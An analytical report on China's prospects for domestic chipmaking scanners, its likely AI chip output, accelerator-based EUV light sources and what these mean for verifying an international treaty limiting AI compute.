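| Yield | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| H100-equivalents per good die | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **H100-equivalents per year** | **5.8 million** | **280,000** | **12,000** |

The high case is almost 500 times the prototype case, although both have the same number of scanners. The number of Chinese scanners is therefore a very poor guide to how many AI chips they could make.

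### Which inputs matter most

Doubling the speed, the working time or the yield doubles the result, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. Speed matters more than any other input because it could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 150 wafers an hour, a factor of 30. Yield varies by a factor of 3.5 between the cases, but it could also be close to zero if the machine can't align its layers well enough. Exposures and working time each change the result by a factor of about two.

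The inputs also tend to go wrong together. A scanner that breaks down often is hard to tune, and a badly tuned scanner spoils more chips and has to run more slowly. The prototype case is therefore more likely than it would be if the inputs were independent.

Die size matters mainly through its effect on yield. Dies in Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, measure about 665 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only about 18 percent of them would work, and a wafer would supply around 4.5 H100-equivalents after packaging, compared with 10 for the Ascend 950. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the 950 was less powerful than its predecessor and took this as a possible sign that Chinese fabs were struggling. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. Both could be right, since a fab with few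 defects has less reason to shrink its dies.

H100-equivalents also measure a chip's performance on paper. McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice, whereas Epoch AI's totals imply about 80 percent. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time waiting for data.

### Why the result is a ceiling

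All three cases assume that the scanners can print 7 nm chips. The first Chinese machines are 28 nm class, and AI Futures Project expects a 2027 production model to make chips below 28 nm only with serious yield problems. If its forecast of large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s is right, the yield for these 25 machines may be far below 10 percent, and the high case applies to a later generation of scanner.

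Many of the machines will also do other work, because the reported customers all have plenty of uses for a scanner besides AI processors. If only eight of the 25 worked on 7 nm logic, every figure in the table would fall by about two thirds, to fewer than 4,000 H100-equivalents a year in the prototype case. But a scanner in another fab can still help with AI. A machine at CXMT could help make the memory that AI chips need, and one at a 28 nm fab could free an ASML scanner for more advanced work. The chips would then come from a mixture of Chinese and foreign machines, which a treaty partner might find harder to account for.

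The estimate also ignores every gap except scanners. A strictly all-domestic 7 nm line would have almost no photoresist today, for example.

Output is also limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms have only begun to make. According to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected the shortage to reduce Huawei's output in 2026. They correctly predicted that there would be enough Chinese HBM for only about 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, and Huawei is using it in half of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that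 with Chinese HBM alone Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers would take roughly a third of the HBM supply, so the national total would be about 1.4 million, a quarter of the high case. By 2030, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei alone could reach 12 to 18 million. Memory would not constrain the low case or the prototype case.

### What China and Nvidia make now

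Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 less powerful or older units in 2025, amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. SMIC makes most of the new dies on imported scanners. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told the House committee on competition with China that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes vary widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call conservative. Nikkei reported a much lower starting point of 20,000 for the whole country, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Chan gives Nikkei's figures as wafers per year, but they are presumably monthly. Tom's Hardware gives the target as a monthly figure,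 and 20,000 wafers a year could hold fewer than ten million phone processors, while Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* supports the lower estimate. It cites a UBS estimate that China can make 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all chips at 28 nm and below, which leaves much less for 7 nm. Hua Hong will add several thousand wafers a month of 7 nm capacity by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The low case for domestic scanners is thus slightly larger than Hua Hong's new 7 nm capacity, and the high case is as large as the higher estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity.

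Analysts disagree about what limits China's AI chips today. Chan says the main bottleneck is advanced fabrication, whereas Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI say it is HBM. Huawei's planned 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for packaging losses. At a yield of 35 percent, that takes only 4,500 wafers a month, which SMIC could spare even if Nikkei's figure of 20,000 a month is right. At 10 percent, it takes nearly 16,000 a month, which would leave little of Nikkei's 20,000 for phone chips. Chan can therefore be right only if yields are very low or SMIC's capacity is well below what SemiAnalysis believes.

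Some evidence suggests that yields are low. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and concluded that the process would yield too poorly for large data-centre chips. Epoch AI, however, reports that Huawei is now using the same process to make the Ascend 950 in volume. The Ascend 950's smaller dies may make this possible, or Huawei may be accepting heavy losses.

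Nvidia makes far more AI chips than Huawei. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would produce 6.75 million in 2026, against one million from Huawei in a middle case and two million in an aggressive one. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output came to under 3 percent of Nvidia's in the middle case and about 4 percent in the aggressive one, falling to 1 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI later put Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share at just under 4 percent. McGuire was arguing against selling more powerful Nvidia chips to China, but Epoch AI's figures broadly agree with his.

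| Source of chips | H100-equivalents per year | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 Chinese scanners, prototype case | 12,000 | 0.05% |
| 25 Chinese scanners, low case | 280,000 | 1% |
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | 4% |
| 25 Chinese scanners, high case | 5.8 million | 25% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 23 million | 100% |

The comparison overstates the relative output of the Chinese scanners, which could not all be in production before 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year, which would reduce the high case to about 6 percent of Nvidia's output and the low case to 0.3 percent.

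Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a directory entry updated on 6 November, covers one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Using satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and expects it to hold 141,000 by early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), also from Epoch AI, puts the site's current capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the low case's rate, 25 Chinese scanners could supply enough chips to fill Horinger in less than four months. In the prototype case, it would take nearly seven years.

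### Whether a small output would matter to a treaty

A country that makes 12,000 H100-equivalents a year cannot compete with Nvidia, but it could still break a treaty, because some proposed limits are very low. Two of the four proposals whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten collected restrict how many operations a cluster may perform each second: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, so a limit of 10¹⁷ is about 100 H100s. At the low case's yield of 10 percent, one wafer supplies about 2.9 H100-equivalents.

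| Limit on a cluster | Proposal | H100-equivalents | Wafers needed | Scanner time, 25 prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring above 16 H100s | Scher and colleagues | 16 | 6 | Half a day |
| Licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second | Miotti and colleagues | 100 | 35 | 3 days |
| Licence above 10¹⁸ | Aguirre | 1,000 | 350 | 1 month |
| Ban above 10¹⁹ | Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 | 3,500 | 10 months |
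| Ban above 10²⁰ | Aguirre | 100,000 | 35,000 | 8.5 years |

Six wafers is less than a normal production batch of 25. Even at a yield of 1 percent, about 56 wafers would exceed the limit of 16 H100s. A single prototype scanner could expose six wafers in about two weeks, although the wafers would still spend months in the fab. Domestic scanners therefore matter for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues as soon as they can print any working AI chips, even if their output would be commercially worthless. They matter for Aguirre's ban only once they are much faster or more numerous.

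The proposals also limit the total operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10²⁵, and Miotti and Aguirre above 10²⁷. If a state collected one year's output from the prototype case in one place and got a third of the chips' peak speed, it could reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month, and 10²⁷ in about eight years. With a year's output from the low case, it could reach 10²⁷ in four months.

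This small output matters much less if a state can hide chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Compared with that, 12,000 new H100-equivalents a year is very little, and a state planning to cheat would do better to hide imported chips before the treaty began. New production becomes the larger worry only after the parties have found most of the existing chips, or if a low-output fab has many years to build a stock.

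Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, which makes them somewhat easier to find. Horinger's 170 megawatts implies about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, so a 10-megawatt site with Huawei chips would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. But a state could split a year's output from the prototype case among three sites and keep each one below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

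## Accelerator-driven EUV light and whether such a plant could be hidden

The Shenzhen prototype and Langdao's light source make EUV light as ASML's machines do, by vaporising tin with a laser. A particle accelerator can make the same light from a beam of electrons. The equipment is much larger, but it could produce more power, and one accelerator could supply several scanners. In 2023 a Chinese plan of this kind set off rumours of a giant chip plant near Beijing. A treaty partner would want to know whether outsiders could find such a plant, and whether they could tell it from a physics laboratory.

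### From electrons to EUV light

An electron gives off light whenever its speed or direction changes. In a storage ring, magnets bend a beam of electrons round a closed loop, where it can circulate for hours at almost the speed of light. Some straight stretches of the ring contain undulators, which are rows of magnets with alternating poles that make the beam wiggle from side to side. An undulator gives off light mainly at one wavelength:

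wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

The magnet period is the length of one pair of poles, K measures how strongly the magnets deflect the beam, and γ is an electron's energy divided by its energy at rest. Deng, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source*, describe a design from Tsinghua University in Beijing with electrons of 600 million electronvolts (MeV), so γ is about 1,174. Their magnetic field implies a period of 1.88 cm and a K of 1.4, which gives

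1.88 cm × (1 + 1.4²/2) / (2 × 1,174²) ≈ 13.5 nm

Reaching the right wavelength is therefore easy, but producing enough power is hard. Bunches of electrons in today's rings are typically millimetres long, and one millimetre is about 74,000 wavelengths of EUV light, so the electrons emit out of step and their waves mostly cancel. Even with a very high current and long undulators, an ordinary ring yields only several watts of EUV, according to *A synchrotron-based kilowatt-level radiation source for EUV lithography* (Jiang et al., 2021).

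If the electrons gather in clumps shorter than the wavelength, their waves add up, and the power grows with the square of the number of electrons. Physicists call these clumps microbunches and rate them with a bunching factor, which is 1 if all the electrons emit in step and close to 0 if they are spread at random. The Tsinghua design would have about a million electrons in each microbunch and a bunching factor of 0.095:

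1.07 million × 0.095² ≈ 9,700

In the ideal case, the light along the beam would be nearly 10,000 times as strong as light from the same electrons spread at random.

### Two ways to bunch the electrons

Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao of Stanford University proposed steady-state microbunching in 2010. An infrared laser beam travels with the electrons through an undulator, and its electric field gives energy to some electrons and takes it from others, in a pattern that repeats with every wave. Electrons with different energies take slightly different times to pass through the next magnets, so they gather into microbunches one laser wavelength apart. The laser acts on the electrons each time they circle the ring, which should keep the microbunches from spreading out again.

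The laser's waves are about 1,000 nm long, though, and EUV light needs structure at 13.5 nm. One earlier Tsinghua scheme for squeezing the microbunches that far needed about a gigawatt of laser power, while the best mirror cavities can store about a megawatt. Deng and colleagues propose a way to manage with a megawatt:

1. Magnets stretch the microbunches, so that neighbouring electrons at any point in the beam have nearly the same energy.
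2. A laser imprints a weak wave of energy differences on the stretched beam.
3. A second set of magnets turns that wave into fine bands of electrons, 76 to each laser wavelength, which then emit EUV light in an undulator.
4. Another laser and more magnets undo the first three steps, and the microbunches go round again.

The design would produce 1 kW of EUV. It needs 52 m of wigglers (strong undulators) to keep the beam compact, and these would emit 97 kW of other radiation. So far the design exists only as calculations. According to the paper, the cancellation in step 4 can never be perfect, the forces between electrons need more study, and nobody has yet worked out how to synchronize the lasers with the arriving electrons.

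A free-electron laser can form microbunches without an outside laser. A linear accelerator sends electrons through a long undulator, and the light they emit near the start travels with them and pushes them into microbunches. The bunched electrons emit more light, which bunches them further. Li (2022), presenting the rival steady-state microbunching design in *Recent progress on a Steady-State MicroBunching light source at Tsinghua University*, puts the power of free-electron lasers at roughly 1 to 10 kW but says they need hundreds of metres of undulator, compared with several metres for steady-state microbunching.

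The American start-up xLight is building a free-electron laser for chipmaking. In June 2026 the US government signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. xLight plans to start using the prototype in 2028 and to demonstrate it on existing EUV scanners. *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (Nguyen, 2026) uses simulations and conceptual analysis to describe the company's longer-term concept, in which one laser feeds several scanners and the accelerator recovers energy from the used electrons. xLight can connect its light source to ASML's scanners, whereas China has no EUV scanner to use with such a source.

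China already has a free-electron laser that reaches EUV wavelengths. Physicists usually describe this light by its energy, which is about 92 electronvolts (eV) at 13.5 nm. The Shanghai soft X-ray facility covers 90 to 620 eV, according to Pei Zhang (2025), in *New Projects in China*, a survey of the country's accelerators. Its pulses peak at a gigawatt, but they last about 100 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) and come at most 50 times a second:

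1 GW × 100 fs × 50 per second = 5 milliwatts

A scanner needs hundreds of watts. Two other Chinese machines, one approved in Shenzhen and one proposed in Dalian, would fire a million pulses a second. If their pulses carried as much energy as Shanghai's, each machine would average 100 W.

### The Berlin experiments

The Tsinghua group and two German institutes have tested microbunching at the Metrology Light Source, a storage ring in Berlin about 48 m in circumference. Few rings are suitable, because the time an electron takes to complete a lap must be almost independent of its energy. In the first phase, published in *Nature* in 2021, the team fired a single infrared laser pulse at the electrons. After one lap, the electrons had formed microbunches, which emitted light in phase at the laser's wavelength and at higher harmonics.

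Tsinghua University's *Microbunching illuminates new technological horizon* says that precise correction on every turn "created steady-state microbunching". A single laser shot could not have done that because nothing held the microbunches together afterwards. The article also says that nobody has yet demonstrated a fully working source.

*Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source*, by Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues, reports the first results of the second phase, which began in 2025. The new laser fires once per turn for up to 1,000 turns, or 160 microseconds. Its peak power is 20 kW, down from 20 MW for the old laser, so each shot changes the electrons' energies about a thirtieth as much. The team cannot measure the light from the electrons while the laser is firing, so they stop the laser after a chosen number of shots and measure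 on the turns that follow. The laser hits only one bunch in a train of 20, and the others serve as a control.

The extra light was very weak after one shot, peaked after three, dipped after about five and rose again at around eight. Simulations predict a similar rise and fall, caused by electrons swinging back and forth inside their microbunches. The light was still strong after as many as 1,000 shots, which may mean the electrons had settled into a nearly steady state.

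The results match theory only loosely. To move the peak from nine shots to two, the team had to change one of the ring's settings by about five times as much as the simulation implied. The team also hasn't yet shown how the result depends on the timing between the laser's waves and the electrons. That timing should matter a great deal if the laser is really trapping electrons.

All of this work used 1,064 nm light, a wavelength 79 times longer than EUV, so microbunching has not yet produced EUV light, the first step toward making EUV chips. In Adlershof's *Small powerhouses for very special light*, Jörg Feikes, who manages the project in Berlin, compares microbunching to the free-electron laser, which took decades to develop.

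The designs are also still changing. In 2022 Li presented a ring 138 m in circumference, with 400 MeV electrons and more than 1 kW of EUV. In May 2026 Zhao, Pan and colleagues described a 350 W ring in *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* and called its parameters self-consistent "for the first time", so the parameters of the earlier kilowatt designs presumably could not all hold at once. Two months later Deng and colleagues proposed another 1 kW design, but they left the forces between electrons for later work.

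### What is happening at Xiong'an

In 2021 the Tsinghua group hoped to build its own ring in Beijing within five or six years if it could get funding. *China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator*, a 2023 article by Zhang Tong in the South China Morning Post, reported that the group was discussing sites with the authorities in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The ring would have a circumference of 100 to 150 m and sit inside a huge factory with several scanners.

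Rumours then spread online that Tsinghua had already built a giant EUV machine at Xiong'an, and a picture of the supposed plant circulated with them. The China Electronics Engineering Design Institute replied that the picture showed the High Energy Photon Source (HEPS), a research facility under construction in Beijing's Huairou district (Fan, 2023, *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine*).

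Little solid news has appeared since. AI Futures Project wrote in June 2026 that the Tsinghua effort had reportedly received money for a test site at Xiong'an, and advised "heavy skepticism" about alternative EUV technologies in general. In August Tom's Hardware still called it an academic project. Pei Zhang's survey lists no microbunching ring, though it covers only research facilities and he says it is incomplete. The group's 2026 papers describe designs and the work in Berlin, and none mentions a ring under construction. Some money may have arrived, but there is no good evidence of an accelerator at Xiong'an. The facility Li described in 2022 was in any case planned for research, with three beamlines (pipes that carry light from the ring to experiments).

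### What an accelerator does not replace

An accelerator replaces the tin, the laser that vaporises it and the collector mirror that the tin contaminates. The scanner still needs its other mirrors, masks, moving stages and resist. Van Gerven, in *China considers particle accelerators as EUV light sources*, uses this point to argue against the idea that microbunching gets round the export controls. More power cannot correct badly shaped mirrors, and the Shenzhen project reportedly lags mainly in optics, so an accelerator would solve the light-source problem, which China is already closer to solving with tin.

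If China had good EUV scanners, an accelerator could greatly increase its chip output. A 1 kW source split four ways would give each scanner 250 W, ignoring losses. At about 90 product wafers an hour, four scanners running half the time would make about 1.6 million exposures a year, enough for 175,000 wafers of 7 nm chips with nine EUV layers each. Even if only 10 percent of the chips worked, the working ones would supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than half of Huawei's 2026 output.

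eeNews Europe's *China's synchrotron EUV litho light source is no sanctions buster* argues that a ring can approach viability only if it serves many scanners. A state that ignored cost could run one with fewer, but it would still have to build the whole ring.

### What a verifier could observe

The table compares a Tsinghua-type microbunching ring with a plasma-based EUV scanner in an ordinary fab. The electrical figures are rough estimates.

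| Signature | Ring | Plasma-based scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footprint | 32 to 48 m across, plus an accelerator to fill it | About the size of a bus, though the Shenzhen prototype fills nearly a factory floor |
| Shielding | Thick concrete around the beam | Nothing comparable |
| Electrical load | A few megawatts | About one megawatt |
| Cooling | A few megawatts of heat, plus liquid helium for superconducting magnets | About one megawatt of heat |
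| Special equipment | Superconducting wigglers, radio-frequency cavities, megawatt laser cavities | High-power laser, tin system, collector mirrors |
| Staff and publications | A small academic field that publishes openly | In Shenzhen, a classified project with staff under false names |

**Footprint.** HEPS is 1,360 m round, or about 430 m across, and Lu and Lu (2026) write in *HEPS* that it looks like a giant magnifying glass from above. A ring 44 m across is no bigger than many factory halls, so satellite images would reveal much less about it. The accelerator that fills the ring with electrons would be perhaps 20 to 30 m long, assuming 20 million volts per metre, the gradient planned for Shanghai's largest free-electron laser. Free-electron lasers are easier to spot because they are long and straight; the Shanghai soft X-ray facility is 532 m long.

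Electrons that stray from the beam hit the walls of the vacuum pipe and produce gamma rays and neutrons, so the ring needs thick concrete shielding. Because the concrete keeps radiation outside the building close to normal levels, a verifier would be more likely to notice the shielding during construction than any radiation once the ring was running. Accelerators also normally need radiation permits, which leave records.

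**Power and cooling.** The ring's radio-frequency system has to replace the energy that the electrons radiate, which is about 100 kW in the design by Deng and colleagues. If the system is 50 percent efficient, it would draw 200 kW from the grid. Magnets, pumps and refrigeration would probably bring the total to a few megawatts. A large fab can draw around 100 MW, so neither the electricity nor the waste heat would stand out beside one. The helium plant is more distinctive, though research facilities and some hospitals also use liquid helium.

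The same design calls for 26 superconducting wigglers, each 2 m long with a field of 4 tesla. Deng and colleagues cite work at Russia's Budker Institute as evidence that such magnets are feasible. An order for 26 of these magnets, together with laser cavities that store a megawatt, would be a strong sign of a high-power source, because ordinary research rings of this size don't need such equipment.

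But foreign suppliers' records might not show the order, because China has a large accelerator industry of its own. Pei Zhang reports that a plant in Wuxi has treated more than 180 domestic superconducting cavities for one Shanghai project. Supplier-based verification works for scanners because so few firms can make them, but that isn't true of most accelerator parts.

The Tsinghua group publishes its designs, lists its unsolved problems and runs its main experiment in Germany with German colleagues. Outsiders know far more about it than about the Shenzhen project, which Reuters revealed most of a year after the team had reportedly finished its prototype. If the Tsinghua group suddenly stopped publishing, that would also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb programme partly because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Scientists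 also stop publishing for ordinary reasons, so a halt would justify questions but would not by itself prove that the work had become secret.

An accelerator used for chipmaking would probably be easiest to identify by the fab next to it. EUV light has to travel through vacuum pipes and loses power at every mirror, so the scanners have to stand near the ring, in a working fab with cleanrooms, gas supplies and wafer handling. A plasma-based scanner needs the same kind of fab but no accelerator, so it would be harder to find.

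### Telling a plant from a research light source

Finding an accelerator would not be enough to identify an EUV plant, because research light sources are legal and China has many of them. People have mistaken HEPS for an EUV project at least twice, in the 2023 rumour and again in a social media post that Hutcheson quoted in 2025. The post called HEPS an EUV "mega source" with 1,000 times the power of an ASML machine. The design range of HEPS starts at 100 eV, just above the 92 eV of EUV light, so its published specifications don't include the right wavelength.

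Other Chinese facilities come closer:

| Facility | Size | Electron energy | Light | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua microbunching ring (2022 design) | 138 m round | 400 MeV | 92 eV | On paper |
| Hefei Light Source | 66 m round | 800 MeV | Up to 1,000 eV | Running since 1991 |
| Ultrafast Transient Experimental Facility, Chongqing | 77 m round | 500 MeV | 7–100 eV | Under construction in late 2025 |
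| Shanghai soft X-ray free-electron laser | 532 m long | 600–1,500 MeV | 90–620 eV | In use |
| HEPS, Beijing | 1,360 m round | 6,000 MeV | 100–300,000 eV | In trial operation since December 2025 |

Judging by specifications alone, the Chongqing ring is the hardest to tell from a lithography source. Its beam current of 500 milliamperes is the same as in the 2026 design by Deng and colleagues, its electrons have almost the same energy, and its range includes EUV. But its published design has no lasers for microbunching, so it should produce watts, not kilowatts. Its only first-phase beamline is for studying materials at 10 to 40 eV.

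Outside users are good evidence that a facility does research. By mid-February 2026 HEPS had hosted 222 experiments from 91 institutions, and it then invited proposals for more. Outside users don't rule out work on chipmaking, though, because that is also a normal use of these machines. *High-Precision Beam Deflection and Diagnostics System for EUV Synchrotron Radiation Illumination* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) describes equipment for steering EUV light from a storage ring into lithography tests. A verifier who treated every such experiment as a violation would raise constant false alarms.

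Inspectors could learn much more about a facility's purpose from its average EUV power and the machines at the ends of its beamlines than from the building. An experimental hall with a dozen different instruments is easy to tell from a cleanroom with a row of identical scanners, so one visit could settle most cases if the treaty let inspectors enter. A test facility with a single scanner, which the Tsinghua group's plans could lead to, is harder to classify. It might print research wafers one year and AI chips the next without any visible change to the building, so inspectors would have to keep track of its wafers.

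## What a treaty loses if China no longer needs foreign toolmakers

Inspectors can only ask to see a scanner if they know it exists. For imported scanners, they can learn this from the sales records of ASML, a firm the Chinese government doesn't control. A Chinese scanner maker keeps sales records too, but the government under inspection could tell it what to write in them.

### What foreign suppliers can do

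Foreign suppliers could help a treaty body in five ways, and Chinese machines would not undermine all five at the same time.

| What suppliers can do | Partly domestic toolchain | All-domestic toolchain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to sell machines | Works while China still lacks one necessary kind | No effect on China |
| Report how many machines they sold | Covers only the foreign ones | Covers only old imports |
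| Observe where machines are | Covers foreign machines that their makers still service | Ends as the old imports wear out |
| Withhold parts and materials | Works, especially for resist and lenses | No effect, except on old imports |
| Supply figures for a ceiling on output | Fails once China has many scanners of its own, unless verifiers can count something else | Fails |

Refusing to sell tools would keep working the longest. A new fab needs every kind of tool, so allied governments can block it by withholding one kind that China cannot make. Triolo, in American Affairs, expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably run with half of its tools made domestically, even without state support. Withholding the other half would still be enough to stop the fab. But refusing sales doesn't affect the tools China already has.

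Counting could fail much earlier, because it depends mainly on who makes the scanners. If a fab has ASML scanners and Chinese machines for everything else, outsiders can still estimate its maximum output. But foreign records leave out the machines that matter most if the scanners are Chinese, even when all the other machines are foreign. Suppose China has 250 imported immersion scanners and adds the 25 domestic ones planned by the end of 2027. Foreign records would still cover about 90 percent of the fleet, enough to estimate national capacity. But a hidden line would need only a few scanners, and a cheating state would choose ones missing from the records.

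Verifiers could count something else that China still imports, such as photoresist. A fab uses some in every lithography pass, whoever made the scanner. If each pass took 2 millilitres (an illustrative figure), a wafer with 34 immersion passes would use 68 millilitres, and 1,000 litres would be enough for about 14,700 wafers. Verifiers could then use Japanese sales records to estimate an upper limit on a fab's output, even if all its scanners were Chinese. The limit would be loose because memory makers use the same resists. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking materials and components but are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to make this worthwhile.

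Suppliers learn where their machines are and whether they are running mainly through service visits. ASML would lose this access under the MATCH Act, and it would never service Chinese-made machines. ASML also collects data from its installed scanners, but it would have to agree to share the data, and a fab could disconnect its scanner.

Withholding parts is more useful for punishing a violation than for detecting one. In the SemiAnalysis article *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) predicted that a US ban on selling or servicing equipment with any American content would leave existing Chinese fabs severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. It would probably take longer, since YMTC has kept its fabs busy for nearly four years without American servicing, though it could still get help from ASML. A ban on photoresist would probably work faster than a ban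 on parts because photoresist spoils.

Losing the ceiling on output matters least, because that ceiling was already far above what China needs for its AI chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council limit each year's production of AI chips, so that no state builds up enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing. No one could tell from a scanner count whether a state was keeping to such a limit, even if ASML had made every scanner.

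Refusing to sell chipmaking equipment to China also makes its chip production harder to track, since it pushes Chinese fabs towards domestic machines. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended both stronger controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment and an effort by intelligence agencies to account for the AI chip supply chain.

### What supplier records already miss

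Supplier records have gaps even for foreign machines. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them, so for production purposes they are a single fab. One building makes advanced processors and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes and can import most of the machines that the first cannot.

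The article shows that wafers for AI chips could cross the bridge, but doesn't prove that they do. It calls the idea that the two buildings share nothing implausible. If that is right, the supplier's record could be correct in every detail and still mislead, because an inspector would find the machine in the named buyer's room while wafers moved between the buildings.

The article gives other examples of the same arrangement. Pengjin, a start-up that isn't on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which is on the list and makes advanced processors. Pensun, another firm not on the list, had a fab next to SMIC in Shenzhen. A buyer can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest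 buyer, but many of the firms in the network were not on the list.

Patel and colleagues report that Lam Research could not export one type of etch chamber from its US factories to China's advanced fabs, but could legally supply the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans were involved. One country's export data would miss such sales, so a treaty body would need records from every factory a toolmaker owns.

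Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because nobody can control how China uses a machine once it is in the country. Treaty verifiers could therefore use supplier records to count the machines in China, but not to identify which fabs make AI chips. If China made its own scanners, the national count would also be in doubt.

### The premises behind the treaty plans

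Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. In their July 2026 paper they divide the work into three problems:

- keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses;
- bringing every new chip under monitoring;
- finding existing chips that somebody has hidden.

The search for hidden chips is expected to fail first as treaty limits get lower. Satellites can see the large cooling plants that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

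Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips. Monitors would track each chip from fabrication to installation, governments would refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and any fab that monitors could not track would have to stop production. Since there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers, the parties could halt all production as a last resort. They concede that a covert fab becomes more feasible as limits fall, because producing less computing power takes a smaller fab, but argue that the fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would have to look for at the same limit.

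Scher and Thiergart also judge that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. They think whistleblowers and international rules might be enough to detect an attempt, and that tracking critical components such as EUV scanners could probably prevent covert production for years. They add the condition that no alternative way of making the chips becomes viable, and they worry that highly capable AI systems might help find one. They write that many verification methods depend on secret chip production being infeasible.

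China's own tools would affect these premises to different degrees. There would still be few suppliers, since China might add only one or two scanner makers. Tracking EUV scanners is already a doubtful way to prevent covert production, because SMIC makes 7 nm AI chips without them. Scher and Thiergart's condition rules out alternatives like an immersion line. Their argument doesn't depend on EUV in particular, but a tracking scheme would have to include immersion scanners and eventually Chinese-made scanners.

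Even if covert fabs remain unable to make frontier chips for years, they could still undermine a treaty with low limits, since about six wafers of 7 nm AI chips could exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Halting all production would depend on the government of each country with a fab. Dutch and Japanese firms could stop supplying a fab that refused to shut down, but this would have little effect on a fab with domestic tools and materials. The loss of foreign suppliers would therefore matter most when the United States and China check each other's enforcement, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside.

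Scher and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They call the supply chain hard to replicate in secret, but caution that China has an emerging domestic one that makes some notable AI chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the version of these notes on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same argument without the caution.

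### A party that complies

If China joined a treaty, declared all of its fabs and kept to the limits, domestic toolmaking would still make its compliance harder to prove. ASML's records can be evidence that a country is complying as well as evidence that it is cheating. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared fab in Sichuan, for example, and ASML could account for every scanner it had sold, the suspicion would be much weaker. A Chinese toolmaker could offer the same accounts, but American officials would have less reason to believe them.

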